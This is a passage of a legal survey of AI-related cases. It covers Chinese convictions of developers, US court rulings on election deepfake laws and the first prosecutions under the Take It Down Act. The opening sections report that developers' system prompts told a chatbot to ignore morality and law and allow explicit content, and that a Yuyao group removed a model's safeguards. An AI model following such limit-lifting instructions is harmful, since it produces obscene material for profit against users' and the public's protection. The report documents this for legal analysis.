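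Investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users. The developers had told the model in its system prompts, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything, that explicit sexual content was allowed and that it could ignore morality and law. Their review process covered only the characters' background stories, which the trial court considered a breach of the Interim Measures.

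In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the court cited the Interim Measures to support the view that a provider is responsible for generated content as its producer, and found that the developers had played a decisive role in what the model wrote.

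The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier, that users had steered the chats towards sex, and that private conversations did little harm to society. On appeal, one of the lawyers asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornography. The request was reasonable, because the developers' role would be harder to call decisive if the foreign model would have produced the same text without the prompts. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned in January 2026 to consider expert evidence and held a second hearing in May.

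The appeal court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. It kept the prison terms but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit. The legal classification had changed throughout the case. According to the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, police detained one of the developers for producing, and prosecutors approved his arrest for both producing and disseminating but eventually charged him with disseminating alone. The trial court then convicted him of producing.

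"Producing" implies that the developer is an author of the text, while "disseminating" implies that the developer passes it on. The appeal court added "disseminating" even though the trial court had accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the features of dissemination. This is puzzling, and early press reports don't give the appeal court's reasons.

At least one other court has applied the same theory to images. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), from China's *Legal Daily* (法治日报), describes six people in Yuyao, near Ningbo, who removed a model's safeguards and sold erotic chats and pictures through a foreign platform. Their service generated more than 370,000 still images but earned only about 170,000 yuan. The court sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for producing obscene materials, and none appealed.

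The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the developers had built, which gave the developers substantial control over the output. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge, accepted that AI can inflate the number of images and said sentencing should take this into account.

Both groups deliberately made their models ignore restrictions. Neither judgment covers an ordinary developer that tried to prevent obscene output but failed to block all of it. The judgments' emphasis on control suggests that such a developer would be in a much stronger position, but a court could also decide that being able to retrain the model is enough to count as control.

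### Direct enforcement and evidence of fault

A regulator enforces some of these duties, while others matter mainly because a court can use a breach as evidence of fault. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that checking filings and security assessments is a large part of the CAC's campaigns. The Guangzhou court didn't fine Tab's operator for leaving out the Article 17 label, but the omission helped to justify damages for copyright infringement.

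| Duty | Case | How it was used |
|---|---|---|
| No fake news | Gansu | Police relied on an older public-order offence |
| File and assess security | Alien Chat | The failure to do either formed part of the facts against the developers |
| Review inputs and outputs | Alien Chat | The trial court found a breach of the Interim Measures, but convicted under criminal law |
| Explicit label | Guangzhou Ultraman | Its absence was evidence of fault |
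| Complaint channel | Both Ultraman cases; Medusa | Its absence or obscurity counted against two companies, and its presence helped a third |
| Consent for voice editing | Beijing AI voice | The court relied on the Civil Code |
| Identity checks | None of these | – |

Using duties as evidence helps the government because private companies find the breaches and pay for the lawsuits. But enforcement then follows the interests of those who can afford to sue. The owner of a famous character has a reason to complain about a missing label, while someone who merely believed a fake picture usually doesn't, even though the label is meant to benefit that person.

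### What official publication hides

Chinese courts and police choose much of what outsiders learn about these cases. The account of Hong's arrest came from a police press release. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that courts also select "typical cases" to teach the public and guide lower courts, though these cases aren't binding. The Supreme People's Court gave Yin's case this status in May 2025, a step the National Law Review compares to an American court marking a decision as precedent.

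Another voice actor had lost a similar case five months earlier, in December 2024, when a court in Chengdu ruled that a virtual voice package called "Meng Shuai" did not infringe his rights. The ruling became public only later, according to Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice*. Until then, the law looked more settled from the published cases than it was.

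The chatbot developer's victory in Hangzhou and the Medusa ruling are both well known, so the authorities do not seem to publicise only the cases that companies lose, though the Medusa judgment was not yet public when Chambers described it. A greater problem than selective publicity is that outsiders cannot work out a rate. Two convictions of developers could be most of the prosecutions or a small fraction of them, and "first case" often means only the first that somebody announced.

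Anonymous judgments make it even harder to tell whether enforcement changed anything. The Guangzhou court ordered a website it called "Tab" to stop generating images of Ultraman, but readers who don't know which website that is can't enter "Tiga" to check whether it complied.

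## 2024 to 2026: US election deepfake laws in court

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The call used his catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged people to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted arranging it. He described it to jurors as a warning about the dangers of AI (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

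Nobody used a deepfake statute against Kramer, and the criminal case against him failed even though the facts strongly favored prosecutors. The fake of the candidate was realistic, the election was two days away, and Kramer admitted he was behind it.

### The Biden robocall

The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced the charges that May: felony voter suppression and misdemeanour impersonation of a candidate. Kramer faced 11 counts of each in a single trial. Prosecutors alleged that the call suggested people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November, according to Ramer in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count on 13 June 2025. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so it is hard to know where the case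 failed. Telling people to "save" their vote implies that they have only one, but doesn't quite say so.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, had more success. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty on Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act because he had disguised where the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, had wrongly given them the highest level of caller ID attestation, in effect vouching for the number (JD Supra), and it settled for $1 million. The FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls, according to Inside Global Tech (2024).

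Private plaintiffs did use that act, along with the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two state laws on political messages. The League of Women Voters reported that the plaintiffs won on all four claims, and three voters received damages. The judgment also bars Kramer from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. The three companies the plaintiffs sued, including Lingo, settled.

AI mattered little to most of this. Kramer would still have broken the caller ID law if he had hired a human impressionist.

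### California's two laws

California's legislators cited the Biden call to justify a much broader law. The dispute over that law began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad labelled as parody. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills that he said made it illegal. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

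AB 2839 took effect immediately and applied to people who distributed deceptive content about an election. It covered realistic fakes of candidates and elected officials that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the law applied for 120 days before an election, twice as long as AB 730, California's 2019 law. Anyone who received a fake could sue, not just the candidate, and reposts were covered too. Satire was legal only if it was labeled as manipulated.

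AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Elon Musk's social network X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical news site the Babylon Bee joined the challenge to the law.

### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 with a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024, about two weeks after it took effect. He issued his final ruling, the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California), on 29 August 2025.

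Both sides agreed that the law had to survive at least strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the Biden call as an example of the danger. He also accepted research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters and discourage some from voting.

California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment allows. But defamation law compensates people for actual harm and fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie, while AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Judge Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination.

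Mendez then listed several less restrictive things that California could have tried:

- It could have banned only false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them.
- It could have banned only false statements about facts such as the date or place of voting.
- It could have let only the candidates who were harmed sue.
- It could have relied on fact-checking and public education.

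California's expert argued that deepfakes are hard to forget and spread too fast for a government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that X's user-written corrections, called Community Notes, and its chatbot, Grok, were already countering deepfakes on a large scale. Judge Mendez found that the state had offered no substantial evidence that the alternatives to the law would fail.

The law's exception for satire, which required a label, didn't save it. At the required text size, the label would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state suggested dropping the rule on text size. Mendez answered that the law would then require comedians, but not people who seriously meant to deceive, to label their work.

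He also found the law too vague, because whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who is watching. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. At the hearing, the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether the Harris parody broke the law, even though the governor had used that video to promote it.

The injunction, which is narrower than some headlines suggested, stops the attorney general and the secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs only. Any other defendant would still have to go to court and cite the ruling, though a judge would probably find it persuasive. The statute also allows private recipients of a fake to sue, and the order doesn't expressly bind them.

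### Section 230 and AB 2655

Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, because requiring a platform to remove users' posts comes very close to holding it liable for them. He ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that no part of the law could survive, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) put the ruling into effect.

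The judge didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. He didn't need to, because California had agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The state seems to be fighting mainly for AB 2655, because the challengers defend the ruling on that law in their March 2026 brief. They also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case history listed no decision as of August 2026.

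If the ruling stands, other states will struggle to make platforms remove election deepfakes, however carefully their laws define the term. Congress doesn't have this problem, since it can make exceptions to its own statute.

### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191, also from 2024, made it a crime to distribute a deceptive digital "advertisement" in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. "Advertisement" meant almost any communication for or against a candidate or ballot measure, except items like bumper stickers. The law applied for about nine months of each election year, from February until the general election. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, or a felony if the offender intended to cause violence.

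The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, sued. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the act down on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Calvert welcomed the ruling in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

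Hawaii argued that no reasonable person would take the Bee's articles for fact, so the law didn't apply to them. Park noted that people had mistaken them for real news. The state also insisted that the plaintiffs were safe, but it never promised not to prosecute them.

Park's reasoning on strict scrutiny mostly follows Mendez's, but the parties gave her more evidence. The state's expert, who had also advised California, agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, but said that teaching them would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state can't restrict speech just because doing so is cheaper. Hawaii already had a law against false information about when and where to vote, and the state conceded that much of what Act 191 banned was already defamation.

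Hawaii's legislature had also done less to document the problem than California's. The court record didn't show that Hawaii's legislators had looked at any deepfake that affected an election or considered a less restrictive law.

O'Brien's planned posts are a harder case than the Harris parody. One was an unlabeled AI-generated picture of President Trump endorsing Josh Green, Hawaii's governor. Some voters would surely believe it, and nothing in the picture marks it as a joke. A rule that protects O'Brien will also protect people who post the same picture to deceive, unless the state can prove their intent.

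### Minnesota's crime and the question of who can sue

Minnesota's law of May 2023 requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election, the same broad wording that a Texas judge criticised in *Stafford*. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces part of the text. The law covers anyone who disseminates a deepfake, or agrees to, and who knows or reasonably should know that it is one. The person shown must not have consented, and the deepfake must be disseminated within 90 days before an election. The legislature has apparently changed the dates since, as FindLaw describes the window as 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or the voting period before an election.

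In September 2024, Kohls also challenged this law, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and on 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld the refusal. It found that Kohls had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. Franson did have standing, a real enough stake in the law to challenge it, but she had waited until 16 months after it passed to ask for an injunction. The judges thought this was too long for someone claiming to need urgent help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

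The law remains in force, but the judges didn't decide whether it is constitutional. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kohls and Franson asked the full court to rehear the case. It is unclear whether the court agreed. If it didn't, the plaintiffs can still seek a permanent injunction in the district court.

Kohls won in Sacramento and failed in Minnesota partly because the facts differed. California had told the court that a voter might believe his Harris video, which made a lawsuit against him quite plausible. But the courts also differ in how readily they let people challenge a law before it is enforced against them. Park relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that tilts "dramatically" towards standing in free speech cases.

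X's own suit against Minnesota had a similar problem with standing. In July 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold until the appeal in Kohls's case was over, but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she ruled that X lacked standing for that claim. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X is "agnostic" about why its users post deepfakes. The crime requires an intent to injure a candidate or sway an election, and X's lawyer admitted that X had never shared a deepfake with that aim.

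The defeat did X little harm, because Minnesota's law hardly threatens a platform that merely hosts a deepfake if such a platform lacks the necessary intent. X has since amended its complaint, and the state has again asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

### Montana and the 2026 midterms

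Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns entered the midterms with no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. In Montana, candidates tried to use the state's new law during the campaign.

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee, Accountability in State Government, had sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to include things like pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces the state's campaign rules. He wrote to the committee to say he was investigating and set a deadline for a reply.

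The committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, sued on 6 May. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that the commissioner then said he would dismiss the complaints. The judge ruled that this didn't end the dispute, and on 16 September she granted a preliminary injunction. She reasoned, much as the courts in California and Hawaii had, that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to the compelling interest of protecting elections.

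Like Mendez's, her injunction covers only the plaintiffs, so the commissioner could still enforce the law against anyone else. In *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, Ambarian (2026) nonetheless expected that voters might see more AI in ads before the election.

Montana's law led a regulator to open an investigation but produced no penalty for the flyers. Like Houston's mayor in 2019, the candidates who complained disliked how an opponent had portrayed them. The pictures were political attacks that courts are especially keen to protect.

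### The argument about timing

The best argument for these laws is that a fake can appear too late for anyone to correct it. The usual American remedy for a lie is for someone else to tell the truth, and that takes time. The Biden call went out two days before the vote, and it went by phone, where Community Notes can't be attached. The courts' suggestion that candidates use existing laws doesn't help much either, because winning a defamation suit two years later brings money but doesn't change the election result.

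But the states weakened this argument by writing laws far broader than it could justify. Candidates in a November election have plenty of time to answer a fake that appears in February or even early August. A ban covering only the last few days before the election would fit the argument much better, but neither California nor Hawaii had one.

It is also unclear whether a ban would work faster than a reply. New Hampshire's attorney general announced an investigation of the Biden call on 22 January, the day before the primary, and the announcement was itself something of a public warning. The FCC's fine came eight months after the call, and the trial came nearly 17 months after it. Penalties can deter the next person, but they don't help voters who have already been deceived. Only a very quick court order could help them, and a judge would have to decide within hours whether a political video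 was true and whether it was satire.

The challengers' deepest objection is that officials, particularly those who belong to a party, cannot be trusted to judge political truth. Newsom's attack on the Harris parody made this fear look reasonable. Park added that such laws would be one-sided in practice, because candidates do not sue over fakes that win them votes.

On the evidence, the challengers are right about the laws that have reached judgment, but that conclusion can't be extended to every possible law because none of the courts considered a narrow one.

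### Which points the courts have decided

The rulings against the states all come from district courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. The only appeals court ruling among these cases did not decide the constitutional question.

| Question | Rulings so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do states have a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes? | Yes, in California, Hawaii and Montana | How much evidence a legislature needs |
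| Can a state broadly restrict deceptive fakes about candidates? | No, in California and Hawaii; probably not, in Montana | A ban limited to the last days of a campaign |
| Can a state make satirists add a label? | No, in California and Hawaii | Small labels on all deceptive fakes, whether or not they are satire |
| Can a state make platforms remove election deepfakes? | No, in California, because of Section 230 | California's appeal, and the First Amendment |
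| Is Minnesota's crime constitutional? | No ruling | The whole question |

A state that wanted to try again could follow Mendez's advice and ban only false statements about how, when and where to vote. Even a ban this narrow has limits. In August 2026 another Eighth Circuit panel, in an opinion by Judge Stras (2026), sided with a group that feared prosecution in Minnesota for saying that certain felons can't vote. But the group was expressing a disputed view of the state constitution, which is quite different from giving people the wrong election date.

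A law about voting procedure would not cover the Harris parody but might well cover the Biden call. However, the jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression, and that charge rested on much the same idea, that he had misled people about their right to vote in November.

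## 2023 to 2026: convictions of people who made and shared sexual deepfakes

Federal prosecutors in the US have had more success with sexual deepfakes than New Hampshire prosecutors had with the Biden robocall. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, was sentenced to 15 years in prison, at least 13 of them for other crimes.

Pressure for a federal law grew after October 2023, when reports emerged of high school students using nudification tools on pictures of their classmates. *The Rabbit Hole*, Beck's report on the first federal cases, mentions Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make explicit images of her and who later testified to Congress. Every state already had some protection against sharing intimate images without consent. But many states' laws did not cover images made with software or AI, according to the National Association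 of Attorneys General's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

### What prosecutors could already charge

Children had much better protection than adults, because prosecutors could treat many sexual fakes of real children as child pornography. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* describes Austin Pittman, an Ohio man who used AI to make child pornography from photos and videos of children he had access to. He had also distributed real abuse images. He got 14 years for two child pornography crimes, neither of which required a deepfake law.

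Older law can also punish someone who keeps such images without sharing them. In September 2026, a man in Utah received a five-year prison sentence after police found digitally altered abuse material on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). The Take It Down Act would not have applied in that case, since it covers only publishing and threatening to publish.

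Adult victims had less to rely on. Federal cyberstalking law requires a course of conduct, so it suits cases like that of a man who harasses his ex-girlfriend for months but is a poor fit for someone who posts a fake of a stranger once and never contacts her.

### The elements of the federal crime

The Take It Down Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without opposition. Its criminal part took effect as soon as the president signed it on 19 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) counts seven separate offences, some for real images and some for digital forgeries. These are the rules for forgeries:

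| | Adult in the image | Minor in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly publishing the forgery online | The same |
| Consent | She did not consent to publication | Not an element |
| Content | Not something she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and not a matter of public concern | No such requirement |
| Harm or purpose | The publisher intended harm, or harm resulted | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
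| Maximum for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

The Act's adult offence is easier to prove than Virginia's from 2019 because psychological, financial or reputational harm is enough, even if the publisher didn't intend it. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone who posts fakes for strangers to enjoy and gives no thought to the woman in them. The Act also treats her consent to the making of an image as separate from her consent to its publication.

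The new U.S. offence covering images of minors excludes anything that already counts as child pornography or as an obscene depiction of child sexual abuse, so the worst images stay under older laws. The new offence probably matters most for nude fakes of teenagers that aren't sexual enough to meet those older definitions.

There are also exceptions for good-faith disclosures, for example to the police, in a lawsuit, or to get help after receiving an unwanted image, as when someone shows a fake to a school counsellor.

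### James Strahler

Strahler, who was 37 when he pleaded guilty, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Beck points out that this is far more than the leading AI companies offer, and infers that Strahler looked for models made for sexual content.

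He sent the women nude images of themselves, some real and some AI-generated, and left voicemails threatening rape. He made fake videos of one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photos from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate the fakes of their daughters if they refused.

One of the women went to the police in Hilliard, near Columbus, after almost two weeks of messages. She had also confided in Strahler, whom she used to date, without knowing that he was sending the messages. He texted her that his heart hurt to see it happening. Police questioned him two days after her complaint, and he admitted sending them. They arrested him on a municipal charge, and he received an order not to contact her.

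In April 2025, three months after the order, one of her co-workers started to receive the images. Police warned him again, but the messages continued, and the woman began to get calls that appeared to come from her bosses' phone numbers. When investigators examined his phone, they found that he was targeting other women too. The local police and sheriff's office referred the case to the FBI, and he was in federal custody by the end of June.

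He also put the faces of boys from his community into AI-generated sexual images and videos. Prosecutors said he created more than 700 images of both real victims and animated people and posted them to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone as showing nudity, violence or morphed child abuse material.

On 7 April 2026 Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The Washington Times (2026) describes these as three federal counts, while Beck reports a second count of cyberstalking in the indictment. Dominick Gerace, the US attorney whose office brought the case, believed this was the first conviction under the Act.

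The sentence followed on 8 September 2026. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported it as the first under the law.

### How much of the 15 years came from the new crime

Gerace said the sentence should warn others that "significant prison time will result" from making and posting such content, according to WHIO-TV, but the new law accounts for little of Strahler's 15-year sentence. Prosecutors charged him with one count of the adult offence, which carries at most two years, so the older crimes account for at least 13 years, and possibly all 15 if the court let the terms run at the same time. Press reports of the sentencing give no breakdown by count.

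The timing also limits what the Act can have contributed. A&E reports that prosecutors filed the federal charges on 23 June 2025, five weeks after the Act took effect. Strahler's campaign had begun in December 2024, and because criminal laws can't apply to what people did before they existed, the new offence could cover only the end of it. This may be why he didn't plead guilty to the Act's separate offence of threatening to publish a forgery, although his messages to the mothers seem to be the kind of threat Congress meant to cover.

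The same federal prosecutors' office won a 14-year sentence against Pittman without using the Act. His crimes differed from Strahler's because he had distributed real abuse images, but his sentence suggests that Strahler would have gone to prison for a long time even without the Act.

Still, only the new count made it a crime in itself to publish a sexual fake of an adult. The cyberstalking offence concerns the harassment, and the obscenity offence concerns the images of children. If Strahler had posted his fakes of the women online and never contacted anyone, the Act might have been the only federal law that clearly applied to those images.

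The Act's sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, welcomed the conviction. Cruz added that "Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye" to such material, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*. But the case concerned a user's conduct, and the platforms' 48-hour removal duty had not yet begun when the defendant pleaded guilty.

### What his guilty plea left undecided

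Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether his images met the definition of a digital forgery, which requires that a reasonable person find the image "indistinguishable" from a real one. The woman who went to the police could tell that the videos were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body wasn't like hers. The test doesn't depend on what she noticed about her own body, but a defence lawyer could argue that anyone would have noticed the gloss. This defence should get weaker as image models improve.

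The Act also doesn't define "publish," and the Congressional Research Service warns that a court could decide that an email or direct message to one person doesn't count. At least one federal court has read "publishing" more broadly, in a case about Twitter's direct messages, but it was interpreting a different provision. If the word remained ambiguous, a court might apply the rule of lenity, which gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Strahler posted images on a website as well as texting them. A man who only sent one fake to his ex-girlfriend's employer would have a better argument that he hadn't published it.

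The largest open question is whether the Act complies with the First Amendment. A court might well apply strict scrutiny, the test that California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws failed. But the Act has more favorable precedents, because the highest courts of six states, including Texas and Minnesota, have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and most of those courts applied strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act shares several features with those laws, such as demanding requirements about the defendant's state of mind and an exception for matters of public concern.

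A defendant could argue that the privacy cases don't apply, because a leaked photograph exposes something private about a person and a fake exposes nothing true about her. The government would have a good answer, though. Judges told California and Hawaii that fact-checks and replies could correct a lie about a candidate. A correction does much less for a woman whose colleagues have watched a fake video of her having sex, because the video humiliates her even if they all know it is fake.

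Congress made this argument slightly harder to defend by covering only fakes that look real, since it is odd to require realism for the crime if the harm doesn't depend on it.

### The Brooklyn charges

Two cases in New York will probably test the new crime better than Strahler's did, because the announced charges include no stalking or child abuse. In May 2026, a year after the Act became law, the FBI arrested Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. Prosecutors in Brooklyn announced the cases together, but the two men do not appear to be connected, according to CP24's *Two men charged with creating AI-generated porn under new law targeting deepfakes* (2026).

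The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* sets out the allegations:

- Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and people viewed them millions of times. The victims in the two cases included actresses, singers and political figures.
- Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures. The albums contained ordinary pictures that changed into sexual ones, and drew nearly a million views.

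Both sets of figures start from about 19 May 2025, so prosecutors seem to have taken care to count only what the men did after the Act took effect.

Hernandez's case is probably the easier of the two to prove. Beck reports that he allegedly advertised the women as people he knew, and that one album used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. Visitors had good reason to think the images were real, and it is hard to see how a yearbook photo is a matter of public concern.

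Shannon allegedly posted fakes of female politicians, so he could try to argue that they involved matters of public concern. That argument seems weak as a matter of common sense, since fake sexual images of a politician have no bearing on her work, but the Supreme Court defines public concern broadly and says that offensive speech can qualify. He could also argue that nobody on such a site believes its sex tapes of famous politicians are real. The test under the Act is whether the image itself looks authentic "when viewed as a whole", and courts will have to decide whether "whole" includes the page around the image.

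Each man faces up to two years in prison on the charge announced, a light maximum for someone accused of publishing fakes of 90 women, though prosecutors may be able to add counts. As of July 2026, Shannon was free on a $50,000 bond awaiting trial. It is unclear whether either case has since produced a plea or a verdict, and both men are presumed innocent.

### The seizure of CFAKE.com

In June 2026 the federal government used the Act against a website rather than a user, seizing the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. They had published hundreds of thousands of deepfake pornographic images and videos of famous women, including heads of state, legislators, journalists and athletes. Visitors could browse by tags such as "forced" and "degradation". The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain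 seizure for violating the Act.

Italy's cybercrime police had told the Americans about the site. US investigators then gathered evidence and shared it with France through the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. The Paris prosecutor's office opened its own investigation, and on 10 June French authorities arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. According to Beck, he is 47 and allegedly helped run the sites. He faces French charges, so his case will not test the American law.

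Seizing a domain is much easier than convicting someone. A federal judge only had to find probable cause to believe people were using the domains to commit crimes under the Act, and the government didn't need to arrest anyone in the United States first. With one warrant, the government also took down far more images than Shannon and Hernandez had allegedly posted between them.

The seizure also shows how the criminal part of the Act can reach a site's operator. Section 230 is no defence to a federal crime. The Act protects people who only provide access to a network they don't control, but the Congressional Research Service says this defence doesn't cover anyone who owns or controls the system used to break the law. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the operator knowingly published forgeries. That would be difficult with a general social network, but an operator whose site sorts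 fakes of famous women by tag would struggle to deny knowing that they are fake.

It is less clear how long such a seizure stays effective. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, said that operators of deepfake sites often buy several domains with different endings so that a site can survive losing one. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, she compared the industry to a hydra, because other services are ready to replace any that closes. The arrest in Nice may therefore matter more than the seizure of the domains, if the man did help run the sites.

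In 2025 Italy also made it a crime to spread AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or voices that could pass as genuine, if this causes unjust harm to a person who did not consent. Unlike the American Act, the Italian offence isn't limited to sexual material.

### Why these cases succeed, and whom they miss

Strahler was unusually easy to catch. A victim complained early, he confessed within days, and his phone contained the evidence. The phone mattered because, according to Koltai, it is often extremely difficult to find out which service someone used without access to their devices or browser history. His conduct also fell under older crimes that prosecutors already knew how to prove.

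The Brooklyn cases depend less on these advantages. The FBI could count the alleged fakes because they were on public pages, and it linked Shannon to his account by comparing his profile picture with his driving records. Someone who posts from a blank profile or from abroad would be harder to identify.

By July 2026, Beck had found three defendants whom the Justice Department had charged under the Act, and he describes them as either very prolific or very persistent. He doubts that the law will do as much about isolated cases, such as an ex-boyfriend or colleague who makes a few fakes of one woman. Those cases may well be more common, but federal investigators have less reason to spend months on each one. The Act leaves state laws in place, so state prosecutors can take these cases, but only where the state's law covers fakes.

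Many offenders are also children. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who had five or six deepfake cases at a time in 2026, said that in most of his cases both the victims and the perpetrators were between 14 and 16. A boy who shares a nude fake of a classmate to humiliate her fits the Act's offence involving minors well. But federal prosecutors normally leave juveniles to the states, and a prison term designed for adults isn't obviously the right punishment for a 14-year-old. Faranda-Diedrich wants schools to teach children about the harm and to call the police as soon as they learn of such images, as they would with any other child pornography.

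People who make sexual fakes of adults and keep them to themselves commit no crime under the Act. A private image harms its subject much less than a published one, and a ban on making it would raise harder constitutional questions. But because the Act doesn't cover these private images, the police often can't use it until the image is online, when deleting every copy may be impossible.

The victim also has little control over a criminal case, and the Act does not expressly let her sue. A separate federal law has let victims of real intimate images sue since 2022, but the National Association of Attorneys General considers it unsettled whether that law covers digital forgeries. The new Act could imply that it does, because it describes a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 law. But Congress also created separate offences for real and fake images and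 did not change the 2022 law, which could imply that forgeries are not covered. In states such as New York, she can sue under state law.

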